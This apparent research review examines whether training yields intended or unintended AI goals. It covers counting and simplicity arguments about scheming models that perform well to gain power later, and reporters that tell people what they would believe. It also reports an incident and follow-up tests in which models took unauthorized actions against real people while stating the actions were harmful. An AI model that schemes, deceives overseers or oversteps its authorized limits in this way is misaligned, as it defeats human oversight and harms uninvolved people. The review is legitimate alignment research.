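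Another possibility is to examine how a person makes decisions internally, since the theorem covers only behavior. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls with a very strong hand instead of folding. She may want to win money and judge from her cards that she probably will. Or she may want her opponent Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and judge from his confident manner that he will. These two reward functions are opposites. If Alice were a computer program, its code could show whether the decision depended on an estimate from the cards or from Bob's behavior.

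This works only if the variable labeled as the chance of winning represents that chance. If Alice is human, an observer would have to find the corresponding quantities in her brain and decide what they represent, which requires assumptions that can't be inferred from her behavior.

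## Do unintended goals win because there are more of them?

The number of unintended goals does not establish that training will probably produce one, because training need not give every goal the same chance. Training adjusts a model according to what it does, and many different goals can lead to the same behavior. Some researchers conclude that training will probably produce an unintended goal, since most goals that would lead a model to perform well in training are not the one its developers intended.

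### Carlsmith's counting argument

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) analyzes this reasoning for one kind of unintended goal. In his terms, a model schemes if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. Such a model must understand the process that trains it and have a goal that extends beyond the episode, the period over which training pushes the model to earn reward.

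Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during each episode. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of model that would earn a high reward:

- A "training saint" values exactly what the developers reward, gold coins in this episode.
- A misgeneralized model values something that nearly always accompanies those coins.
- A reward seeker values the reward itself.
- A schemer has some long-term goal and collects coins because doing well in training will help it gain power.

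Saints, misgeneralized models and reward seekers each need a fairly specific goal, while almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer. According to the "strict" counting argument, training will probably select a schemer because the possible high-reward models include more schemers than non-schemers.

Even if most possible goals are bad, it doesn't follow that a trained model's goal will probably be bad. Most arrangements of car parts are not cars, but people still build cars. Carlsmith avoids part of this mistake by counting only models that earn a high reward. But training may still favor some of those models over others, so he does not endorse the strict version of the counting argument.

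Carlsmith illustrates the problem with invented numbers. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each training step can halve the possibilities, 100 steps of selection against schemers would cancel their advantage, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps. Even if each step made schemers only 0.01 percent less likely relative to other models, about 693,000 steps would cancel the advantage. But if schemers earned the same reward and nothing else in training favored either group, no number of steps would change the odds. Carlsmith expects some selection against schemers, because they have to work out how good performance serves their long-term goal and when to stop cooperating, and this extra reasoning may reduce their performance.

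He is persuaded by the "hazy" version of the counting argument, which he calls "unprincipled and informal". There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training avoids them.

Carlsmith compares this to guessing where someone called Bob ate dinner. Suppose a town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If every restaurant is equally likely, the chance that Bob ate Chinese food is 91 percent. If every cuisine is equally likely, it is 33 percent. Someone who gives both approaches equal credence arrives at 62 percent. The number of restaurants matters, but how much depends on the credence given to each approach, which can't be determined by counting restaurants.

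Carlsmith estimates about a 25 percent chance that standard training would produce a schemer, if the model is goal-directed, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than people. He bases this estimate partly on arguments that don't depend on counting.

### Why don't networks just memorize?

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies by applying the same reasoning to memorization. There are far more ways to memorize the training data than to generalize from it, because a network that only memorizes can give any outputs on new inputs, while one that generalizes has to give the right ones. By the counting argument's reasoning, training should therefore produce networks that memorize, but in practice trained networks usually generalize.

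Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 functions from pairs to sums. About 10^430,096,561 of these functions fit the training problems, and almost none of those are right on even half of the new problems. Yet the trained network did generalize.

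Counting functions equally applies the uniform prior of the no free lunch theorems to the functions that the *learner* might end up with, instead of to the possible *target* functions. The expected error is the same in both cases, because Wolpert's formula depends only on how often the learned function and the target disagree. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the training data would get one new sum in 19,999 right. The network's success shows that training does not pick functions this way.

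Networks can also learn solutions that generalize badly. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data. Their parameters were often close to those of normally trained networks, one of which got 98.5 percent of new examples right.

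The parody refutes the strict argument if that argument treats all functions as equally likely, but it does not show that training finds the *intended* function. Addition is a short rule with no obvious alternative of similar length, and the new problems were the same kind as the training problems. The CoinRun agent also handled new levels well, but it pursued the wrong goal. Good performance on new examples is evidence that training tends to produce broad patterns over memorized answers, but not that it tends to produce one broad pattern over another.

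Carlsmith made a similar point in reply. Anyone who uses this evidence against scheming has to identify the property that leads training to avoid memorization and show that schemers lack it. That property can't simply be consistency between training and later use, because a schemer pursues the same long-term goal in both.

Belrose and Pope think the parody defeats the hazy argument too, since there are also "lots of ways" for a network to memorize. Carlsmith answered that giving memorization substantial weight would have been reasonable before anyone had tested it. He thinks the result reveals little about other questions, just as learning that Bob prefers golf to the cinema, despite the town's many cinemas, reveals little about his taste in food. This is a fair defense of the hazy argument as a starting point for someone who knows very little, but it also means direct evidence about training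 should quickly outweigh the argument.

### What should the argument count?

In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whose version of the argument Carlsmith discusses, objected that a sound argument has to count programs or parameter settings instead of functions. Suppose a learner sees some points on a straight line. Only one function continues the line, but many programs compute it, because a short program leaves most of the memory free, and the free part can contain anything. Countless other functions memorize the points and do something else in between. Far fewer programs compute each of these, because the memorized data fills much of the memory.

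The tiny language from the first section shows the effect. In that language, "act if B" takes 3 bits and a complete table takes 9. Suppose every string of 9 bits is equally likely, and the system ignores any bits left over after a complete description. Of the 512 strings, 144 give a rule that fits the four training cases, and 65 of these give "act if B". Of those 65, 64 begin with its short description and one spells out its table. The intended rule is only one of sixteen that fit, but it has a probability of 45 percent because counting programs favors rules with short descriptions.

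Giving possibilities the same probability because there is no reason to favor any of them is called the principle of indifference. It gives a different answer for each way of listing the possibilities. In this table, D again means "A and B differ":

| What is equally likely | Probability of the intended rule after training |
|---|---|
| "The intended rule" and "some other rule" | 50% |
| The sixteen rules that fit | 6% |
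| Strings of 9 bits, with features B, A and S | 45% |
| Strings of 9 bits, with features A, D and S | 1% |
| Weights of the single-unit network, with features B, A and S | 29% |

A learner that weights rules by simplicity can therefore give the intended rule a probability much higher than one in sixteen, or a lower one.

Hubinger's reply shows that counting can be compatible with generalization, but not whether most of the programs that do well in training have unintended goals. One commenter argued that they do, using the example of a program that contains the words "the goal is" followed by whatever happens to be in memory. If 20 bits specify the goal and only one setting is the intended one, unintended goals outnumber it by about a million to one. On this argument, unintended goals win even if none of them is simpler than the intended goal, because the program leaves the 20 bits unspecified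 and almost every setting of them gives an unintended goal.

This works only if nearly every setting of those 20 bits leads to good performance in training, which requires a model that understands its training and plans around it. The commenter accepted that the CoinRun agents were far from capable of this. A program for "act if S" does no such planning, and it fails half the training cases.

The example also assumes that a network stores its goal in a separate place, and that training samples networks much like drawing programs at random. Hubinger would like to count real parameter settings but thinks researchers don't understand them well enough. Belrose rejects idealized computer programs altogether as a guide to neural networks.

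Pope has argued that counting parameters favors honest models over schemers, which perform well in training to serve a hidden long-term goal. The hidden goal, and the reasoning from it to good performance, use up parameters that would otherwise be free to vary. Pope compares this to an image generator that first creates a hidden picture of a llama, deletes it, and then draws what the user asked for. If schemers were favored because there are many possible hidden goals, this generator should be favored too, since there are many possible llamas and only one way to leave them out. But producing the llama also uses up parameters. Hubinger replied that a schemer's reasoning might save parameters elsewhere, because a schemer can work out which behavior training rewards instead of storing it. Both accounts are plausible, but neither side has measured how parameters get used in a trained model.

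### Indifference between goals

The essay *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) compares the counting of goals to Bertrand's paradox, a classic problem about random lines. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle, then draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "random" means:

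- If both endpoints are random, the probability is 1/3.
- If the chord's distance from the center is random, it is 1/2.
- If the chord's midpoint is a random point inside the circle, it is 1/4.

The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a given length depends on how someone draws the chord. Likewise, estimating the probability that an AI system has a particular goal requires information about how training produces goals.

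A commenter on the essay objected that under almost any reasonable way of describing goals, friendly ones make up a tiny share unless somebody builds friendliness into the description. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, since it treats the possible descriptions as equally likely. The author also pointed out that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences that produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet mice have legs because evolution selected for them. The comparison supports optimism only if training selects for the intended goal as effectively. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but weaker evidence the less the count reflects how training works.

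In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges likens counting arguments to the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare to have arisen by chance. The comparison is fair for arguments that ignore selection, but less fair for Carlsmith's, which counts only models that training would reward.

Belrose and Pope regard a goal as a compact description of behavior, and expect training to produce a collection of habits that different situations activate. They reject the idea that a model has a "goal slot" whose contents explain its behavior. They also reject the philosopher Michael Huemer's view that the principle of indifference applies only to variables that explain the others. If both ideas were right, indifference might apply to goals but not to behavior, and the parody about memorization would no longer be a fair comparison.

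The philosopher Jerry Fodor posed a puzzle about whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. Where nearly all such dots are flies, both aims help the frog equally, so natural selection can't favor one over the other. Belrose and Pope respond that there is no precise inner aim to find, and that selection only has to produce the right behavior in the situations an animal is likely to meet.

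This response weakens arguments that depend on a hidden goal, but it doesn't solve the problem of unintended rules. The intended rule and the proxy lead to different decisions whether or not the system has anything worth calling a goal. A frog's behavior in a room full of black pellets would also show the difference. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is an open question which learned patterns gain influence in unfamiliar situations.

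### Are unintended goals simpler to represent?

Carlsmith treats simplicity as separate from the counting argument, which doesn't depend on how simple any individual goal is. The simplicity argument is that so many long-term goals would motivate a schemer that training could select an especially simple one, whereas the other kinds of model have fewer possible goals. Carlsmith warns against calling schemers "simple" merely because they are numerous and therefore probable, since that would only repeat the counting argument.

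He measures simplicity by the number of parameters a network needs, because this avoids choosing a programming language. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, and at most 1 percent of them encode concepts as complex as honesty, of which there are at least 10,000. Each concept then takes about a million parameters on average. A goal that needed only one parameter would save about a millionth of the model's capacity.

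The real saving in parameters is probably much smaller, because a schemer has to understand honesty and reward anyway to perform well. The difference lies in how many parameters it takes to make one of these concepts the model's goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to point to any of them. At one parameter per bit, the simplest possible goal would save at most about 50 parameters compared with a typical one, or a twenty-billionth of the model.

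Carlsmith concludes that the advantage is very small, but that conclusion depends on why simplicity matters. He finds it most plausible that a simpler goal helps by freeing parameters that the model can use to get more reward elsewhere, in which case freeing 50 out of a trillion would make almost no difference. But if training behaves like a prior that halves a model's probability for every extra bit, saving 50 bits is a huge advantage. The same prior would also penalize a schemer for its additional reasoning. If that reasoning needed 50 more bits than the other model's, the advantage would disappear.

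If training also favored simple goals very strongly, a model trained only to collect coins might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, if that happened to be the simplest long-term goal. Carlsmith doubts this and expects a model's goals to be related to what was important in training. But if importance in training makes a goal simpler to adopt, it also makes the intended goal and the goal of getting reward simpler to adopt.

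Belrose and Pope think the known biases of neural networks count against scheming. Networks tend to combine many short computations, while scheming seems to need long chains of reasoning. Networks also favor functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to switch its behavior when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. These biases are reasons to expect some selection against schemers, but they don't show how much. A capable language model already has to respond to small differences in a text, such as the word "not", so training can overcome the second bias when that improves performance. Their estimate that scheming has perhaps a 0.1 percent chance or less of arising spontaneously is therefore much more confident than these arguments justify.

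The two sides start from different default assumptions. In *Summing up Scheming AIs (Section 5)*, Carlsmith considers a model that has goals, understands its situation, and would do nearly as well in training with any of a wide variety of long-term goals. He asks why anyone would assume that training had *not* produced a schemer. His question is persuasive only if all three conditions hold, and Belrose and Pope dispute the idea of goals it relies on.

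### Combining selection with priors

More recent work treats the number of goals as one consideration among several. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen, 2025) predicts a model's motivations from selection and "implicit priors". Through selection, a motivation gains influence if it leads to behavior that training strengthens. Implicit priors are everything else that makes some motivations more likely than others. Mallen compares combining the two to Bayesian updating, in which evidence shifts a prior without replacing it.

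As an invented example for the three-feature system, suppose pretraining makes the intended rule, "act if B", 1,000 times as likely as the proxy, "act if A". Suppose also that each label the raters get wrong in fine-tuning doubles the odds in favor of the proxy. Ten mistakes then roughly cancel the intended rule's advantage, and twenty make the proxy about 1,000 times as likely.

Mallen identifies three kinds of motivation that selection could maximally favor in a simplified model of training. "Fitness-seekers" pursue reward, or influence over the model's later behavior, for its own sake. Schemers pursue that influence as a means to something else. "Kludges" are mixtures of narrower motivations that together earn the maximum reward. If the reward is flawed, the intended motivation is generally not among them. For example, if some of the tests for a coding model are wrong, a model motivated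 only to write correct code will lose reward on them.

The intended motivation can still win. Training rarely produces the best possible behavior, and many current models finish reinforcement learning without exploiting flaws in the reward because they never tried to. Their behavior stays closer to that of the pretrained model. Mallen therefore treats selection as crucial but not overriding.

Mallen treats counting as a prior that favors schemers over fitness-seekers, and other priors can oppose it. Skipping the reasoning about long-term goals is faster, which favors fitness-seekers. A schemer that only earns reward in training might also lose its unused long-term goal and become a reward seeker. The intended motivation may have a high prior too, because developers describe it to the model and pretraining teaches the model to imitate people. Mallen doesn't assign numbers to these priors,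 so the account organizes the disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

Developers also test models and change the training when they dislike the results. In some tests, they offer a high reward for harmful behavior. A reward seeker would accept the offer and reveal itself, while a model that wanted influence after training would refuse. Such tests remove some unintended motivations but can leave others that are harder to detect.

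In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen says the model leaves out how an AI system's motivations might change when it reflects on them, which could be the main influence. It also leaves out changes that spread among AI systems after training, much as culture spreads among people.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a more specific account of the prior in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, the number of conceivable goals matters less than which characters the pretraining text makes likely. A character who wants to maximize hydrogen would start with almost no probability, even if that goal is simple to describe, but characters who flatter or deceive would start with more because they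 are common in human writing.

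## Are human values simple for a model that already understands people?

Human values probably take an enormous number of bits to describe from scratch, but a model that has learned about people from text may need only a short further description to pick them out. This favors the intended rule only if the descriptions of rival rules don't become just as short.

### Complex and fragile values

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the best-known argument that values are complex. In his example, someone whose mother is inside a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its center. Throwing her out of the building would grant that wish. Adding a wish that she survive isn't enough, because she could survive with terrible burns, and each further condition leaves out something else the person cares about. In a passage that Matthew Barnett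 quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Yudkowsky concluded that the Kolmogorov complexity of all the judgments a person would make is finite but not small.

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky separately claims that leaving out a single part of human values can make the result worthless. For example, a mind with every human value except the dislike of boredom might replay one excellent experience forever. A mind that valued the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not the discovery or the help itself, might pursue the feeling alone. Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would be.

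Values could be complex without being fragile. A photograph takes millions of bits to store, yet a few wrong pixels hardly matter. One wrong digit in a ten-digit phone number connects the call to the wrong person, even though the number takes only about 33 bits. How much an omission matters also depends on what the system can do. The mind in the boredom example controls the whole future, and nobody can correct it. An assistant with the same omission might book the same restaurant every week until its user complained. Yudkowsky leaves the full defense of the essay's claim to his other writing, and the essay's examples make fragility plausible for extremely powerful optimizers, but not for learned systems in general.

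The essay also uses the phrase "no free lunch", but to mean that a good future won't come about unless something that values it works to create it. That meaning is unrelated to the theorems.

### Description length given a model

One reply to the complexity argument is that a learner seldom starts from nothing. Let V be a rule that describes what people value, and let M be a trained model. The conditional description length K(V | M) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces V when it can use M. Up to a small constant c,

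K(V) ≤ K(M) + K(V | M) + c,

because describing M and then picking out V with its help is one way to describe V. If V takes ten million bits from nothing, M may already contain nearly all of that information, leaving perhaps 200 bits for K(V | M).

A library catalog works the same way. Sending a long novel takes millions of bits, but 24 bits are enough to identify one book among 16 million to someone who has the library. Somebody has to fill the library first, and pretraining does this for a language model, because knowing what people want helps it predict what they write.

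The shorter description matters for fine-tuning because a yes/no label supplies at most one bit, so picking out one of 2^L equally likely rules takes at least L labels. That minimum would be ten million labels for a rule described from scratch, but only 200 for a pointer into the model.

People who considered values complex had already allowed for this. Barnett quotes a page from Arbital, a website Yudkowsky helped create, about a function that would infer human values from evidence. The page called it plausible that such a function would be much shorter than a direct description of the values, but added that, as of 2017, nobody had proposed a formal version that survived criticism.

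### Natural abstractions

A model that predicts people accurately may still offer no short way to specify their values. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the researcher John Wentworth imagines a model that simulates every molecule in some people's bodies. The model contains everything about their values, but only in the way that their bodies do. To use those values as a target, someone would still have to specify which patterns of molecules amount to them, and that specification could be very long.

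Real neural networks seem better organized. Wentworth points out that networks trained only to predict often represent a concept such as "tree" simply, for instance in the activity of one or a few units. He explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of only the information about an object that matters far away from it. The exact positions of a tree's molecules make no predictable difference at a distance, because the motion of the air masks their effects. A network with limited capacity can't track such details, so networks with different designs should arrive at similar summaries. Researchers can test whether this holds for values by comparing how separately trained models represent them.

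Wentworth argues that human values may be a natural abstraction even though evolution put them together from heuristics that happened to help survival. He compares them to trees, which are also a complicated product of evolution, though "tree" is still a useful summary. He gave about a 70 percent chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values.

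Wentworth now makes a narrower claim, that the things people care about are natural abstractions. He is unsure whether values themselves are. A model might have clear concepts of novelty and friendship, for example, but not of how much of one people would give up for the other. In Yudkowsky's boredom example, the mistake is giving novelty no weight at all.

Mistakes are also a problem for the hypothesis. A model that predicts people has to account for their errors as well as their values, but a summary of behavior need not separate the two, as the example of the dieter and the cake showed. "What this person would choose" and "what an onlooker would approve of" may be at least as natural as concepts as "what would benefit this person".

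Even if a model represents values simply, fine-tuning still has to use that representation. Wentworth hopes imperfect data could help. Feedback is only a proxy for what people want, but a learner might find it easier to use an existing representation of values than to model how the feedback was produced. The data would have to be good enough to point to values but noisy enough to hide the details of the process that produced it. This resembles the window of dataset sizes that Marty and colleagues found in their compression experiments. Wentworth warns that there may be no such window. He also expects most training objectives to be so far from human values that even a little data would reveal the difference.

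Assuming a simple representation exists, he put the chance that fine-tuning would use it successfully at 10 to 20 percent, and the chance of the whole path working in the short term at about 10 percent. The failure he most expected was a system that only appears to work, because developers keep the versions that seem to do what they want.

### What language models' answers show

By 2023, GPT-4 could answer ordinary ethical questions sensibly, and it usually did what users meant even when their words literally asked for something else. Barnett took this as evidence about the problem of specifying a function that people can query about any outcome and that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. Solving this problem takes more than a system that understands values, since such a system might lie or stay silent, but it doesn't require one that cares about them. According to Barnett,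 MIRI researchers had expected specifying such a function to be difficult. In a 2016 paper he cites, Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task", but people could get GPT-4's judgments by asking for them.

Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a very capable AI system to predict human judgments well. He said the hard part was getting values into the system's preferences, and that their complexity made this harder because so much detail had to end up there. Barnett accepted a summary of his position in which the short instruction "call GPT and ask it what's good" now supplies that detail. One commenter objected that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers" is also a short instruction. Another replied that a stranger on the phone would lack context and be too slow, while a language model can be part of the system that makes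 the decision.

Barnett seems right that language models made it much easier to specify values well enough for everyday decisions. Using the same value function as the target of a powerful search is riskier. Suppose a system considers a million plans, ten of which are excellent. The function gives all ten the top score, but also wrongly gives it to one in 10,000 of the others. About 100 bad plans then get the top score, so a plan picked at random from the top-rated ones is bad about 91 percent of the time, even though the function scored only 0.01 percent of all plans wrongly.

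In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett also considers whether GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it. He thinks this is possible but less plausible than the simpler explanation that GPT-4's good behavior generalizes, as many other learned properties do. He adds that this doesn't immediately show that systems smarter than people will be easy to align. However, a system that does what raters approve of would also behave well wherever raters judge well.

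### Cheap pointers to the wrong rule

A model that understands people also understands raters, so pretraining can shorten the descriptions of both the proxy and the intended rule. How strongly a preference for simplicity favors one over the other depends on the difference in length, however short both descriptions are.

Suppose that, for some pretrained model, pointing to "what people value" takes 200 bits and pointing to "what raters approve" takes 180. If a rule of length L gets a weight of 2^(−L), the ratio of the weights is

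2^(−180) / 2^(−200) = 2^20 = 1,048,576.

Approval therefore starts out about a million times as likely, although both pointers are far shorter than a description from scratch. A better model doesn't necessarily remove this advantage. If it shortens both pointers by 100 bits, the ratio stays the same. If it halves them, to 100 and 90 bits, approval is still 1,024 times as likely.

These numbers are invented, and the order could be reversed. Text contains explicit signs of approval, such as ratings and thanks, while a pointer to "what people value" must also specify whose values count and whether to correct their mistakes. On the other hand, a pointer to approval has to pick out the right raters, and "good" is among the most common words in English. Nobody has measured the length of either pointer in a language model.

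Evidence that separates the two rules can quickly overturn a 20-bit disadvantage. Suppose developers add cases in which value and approval differ, labeled by someone who can recognize what people value. To allow for errors, each rule assigns a probability of 0.9 to the label it predicts and 0.1 to the opposite label. Every label that agrees with "what people value" then multiplies the odds in favor of that rule by 9.

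| Separating labels that favor "what people value" | Odds between the two rules | Probability of "what people value" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 to 1 for approval | 0.0001% |
| 4 | 160 to 1 for approval | 0.6% |
| 6 | 2 to 1 for approval | 34% |
| 7 | 4.6 to 1 for value | 82% |
| 8 | 41 to 1 for value | 98% |

If the rules gave their own answers a probability of 0.99, each label would multiply the odds by 99, and four labels would be enough. In general, if each label multiplies the odds by r, making up a difference of d bits takes more than d / log₂ r labels.

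The same arithmetic applies to labels that reward approval. Suppose 1 percent of 100,000 training cases separate the two rules, and the usual raters label all of them. If 900 of those labels match approval and 100 match value, the difference of 800 labels is worth about 2,500 bits in favor of approval. Even if "what people value" had started with the shorter pointer, a head start of 20 bits would make no difference. (Real training may not weight rules by 2^(−L) at all, so this is only a rough guide.)

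### Answering truthfully or predicting a belief

The same competition arises with plain facts, so it doesn't depend on values being complex or disputed. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe an AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. If a plan involves tampering with the camera, the predictor may represent the tampering in its internal calculations and still correctly predict a video in which the diamond looks safe. To find out what is happening, developers train another part of the system, the reporter, to use those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

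Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people are confident of the answer. Two very different reporters fit all of these cases:

- The direct translator finds where the predictor's calculations place the diamond and puts this into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person who saw the video and the actions would believe, and answers with that.

The two reporters give different answers when a plan would fool the person watching. They correspond to the rules "act if B" and "act if A", and here too, mistakes in the labels favor the wrong one.

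Whether simplicity favors the truthful reporter, the direct translator, may depend on how close the predictor's concepts are to human ones. The translator needs only a way to match human concepts with the predictor's, while the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason about the world. But the simulator's length doesn't depend on the predictor, whereas the translator may grow as the predictor's concepts become more remote from human ones. Finding the diamond is easy if the predictor represents solid objects, but if it represents only atoms or physical fields, the translator needs a complicated rule for recognizing a diamond among them.

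For example, suppose the human simulator is 10 million bits long, and the translator is 1 million bits long plus 3 million for every level of description between the predictor's concepts and human ones. With two levels, the translator is 7 million bits long, so a penalty on length selects it. With four levels, it is 13 million bits long, so the penalty selects the human simulator.

The simulator may need far fewer bits if the predictor has already learned about people. Most of the simulator's 10 million bits describe how people reason, and a predictor trained on human writing may already contain such a description. The simulator could then point to that description instead of including its own, just as the translator points to the predictor's information about the diamond. If natural abstractions make "where the diamond is" easy to find inside the predictor, they may also make "where people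 think the diamond is" easy to find.

Christiano and colleagues also consider other penalties, including one on computing time. This could favor the translator, because it can reuse work the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to work out what a person would conclude. They consider this more promising than a penalty on length, but even the translator could be slow if the predictor is very large.

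Another penalty discourages the reporter from relying on the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. This penalty fails if a robber disables the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. Once the predictor has computed that the camera will keep showing a diamond, the reporter can infer that nobody will notice a theft. It can then answer that the diamond is safe before the predictor has computed whether the theft takes place.

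A later proposal rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since the human simulator otherwise uses little of it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the simulator uses that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that fit the video. Its answers then vary as required without becoming more truthful.

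All of these counterexamples are constructed. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure, however unlikely. Their argument shows that a preference for simplicity can't be relied on to prevent human simulators, but it doesn't show that training usually produces them.

### Judging an action harmful and taking it anyway

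A system that gives truthful answers may not act on them. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions against real people unconnected to the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The model had described its targets as simulated, so one possible explanation was that it had misunderstood its situation.

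In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by recreating the situation in an offline simulation. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the model's summary of its earlier work that suggested or stated that the person it was about to target was real and outside the test. They then either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the person and the limits of the test.

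The added information changed the model's answers but not its actions. After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that continuing would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still continued in every observed run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it stopped in most runs but continued in 3 of 25.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, frequently took the action in situations where they said it would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the wording of the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the person was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have behaved better partly because it more often recognized that the situation could be a test of its alignment.

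A possible explanation is that alignment training generalizes better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. This would fit what Kutasov and colleagues reported about an earlier Claude model, whose safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chat. Järviniemi and colleagues could not check this explanation because they lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5.

The models may also not have considered the harm until someone asked. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 percent of the runs in which it went ahead contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the model could have had the relevant knowledge without using it. This explanation doesn't cover the runs in which a model considered the harm and continued, often after stating that the people or their surroundings were simulated.

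The results partly support both sides of the dispute between Barnett and Yudkowsky. With enough information, people could ask the model whether an action was harmful and get the right answer, as Barnett's argument predicts. But being able to give that answer didn't control what the model did, and Yudkowsky emphasized this gap between a model's answers and its actions.

Developers could try to close the gap by separately asking a model before each risky action whether it would do harm, and blocking the action if the answer is yes. This check would have caught many of the simulated cases with 16 additions. It would be less reliable with the information Mythos 5 originally had, because the model then often judged the person to be simulated and gave invalid reasons.

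## What happens when language models are trained on particular values?

Training a language model on one value usually changes how it acts on other values, and researchers can so far predict only part of the change. A few thousand examples of bad medical advice can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. But training on thousands of examples of good conduct may do little to improve a model's behavior except on tests that resemble those examples.

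### Forty-nine values, one at a time

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) made the broadest measurements in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They reduced Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, to 66 values that a single reply can follow or violate. One is giving honest feedback on creative work when false praise is tempting, and another is avoiding unnecessary padding.

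The researchers trained models on these values in two ways. In preference training, a model learned from 4,000 pairs of answers per value, where one answer in each pair clearly fit the value better. Public datasets had enough such pairs for only 49 of the values. In the other method, a model learned to imitate 5,000 sample answers from a different model instructed to put the value above everything else. The researchers applied both methods to four base models from the Olmo and Qwen families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and trained a separate copy for each value. This gave them 392 trained models to compare across the 49 values.

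Each of the 11,188 test scenarios put two of the 66 values in conflict, which gave about 340 scenarios per value. In one, a gardener with no time to check local advice demands a definite yes or no about pruning roses before a frost, so giving a confident answer conflicts with being honest about the uncertainty. A language model judged how well each reply served the value in question, and averaging these judgments gave a score between 0 and 1.

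Let a be the base model's score on some value and a′ its score after training on a different one. The generalization score is

- (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rose or stayed the same,
- (a′ − a) / a if it fell.

If a is 0.6 and training raises it to 0.7, the generalization score is 0.25, because the model has closed a quarter of the gap between 0.6 and 1. If training lowers it to 0.45, the score is −0.25, because the model has lost a quarter of the original 0.6. A score of −1 means that the model never follows the value after training. Equal changes in a can get very different scores, since a rise from 0.9 to 0.95 scores 0.5 and a rise from 0.1 to 0.15 scores less than 0.06.

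Training had the intended effect on the trained value, whose average score was between 0.26 and 0.42 across the eight combinations of base model and method. It also changed other values, though by less. In the smaller Qwen model after preference training, other values changed by an average of 0.18 in one direction or the other, more than half the average change of 0.33 in the trained value. The worst side effect was a change of −0.79 in another value.

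Because every scenario makes two of the values compete, a gain for one is mostly a loss for another. The scores therefore measure how training reorders a model's priorities, and are poorly suited to detecting whether it gets better or worse at everything. Other studies have found that training on an attractive value can do outright harm. Liu and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories and give problematic advice.

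### Predicting the side effects

If training a model on one value mainly affects similar values, developers could forecast side effects by measuring similarity before training. Liu and colleagues compared several ways to measure it. The simplest uses a program that converts each value's written description into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Earlier catalogs of AI values used this method.

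Another method compares values using the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. The base model writes some answers that follow a value and some that oppose it. The researchers then take the average difference in activations between the two groups, which they call a persona vector. Two values count as similar if their vectors point in nearly the same direction.

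Liu and colleagues then ranked all pairs of values by similarity and by generalization score, and calculated the rank correlation ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The best activation-based methods reached 0.45, while the descriptions reached only 0.05. No measure of this type could have exceeded about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions while training effects are not. For example, training on honesty may change tact more than training on tact changes honesty.

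Suppose a developer compares two possible side effects and predicts that the one between more similar values will have the higher score. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.45 makes this prediction correct about 65 percent of the time. The figure would be 52 percent using descriptions and 86 percent at the ceiling.

Descriptions may predict poorly because they capture what a value is about better than how it changes a reply. "Acknowledging uncertainty" and "giving clear, appropriately confident answers" are both about confidence, but they often have opposite effects on a reply. The same text-comparison program predicted much better when it compared sample answers instead of descriptions, so part of the improvement came from comparing behavior, not from access to the network's internals.

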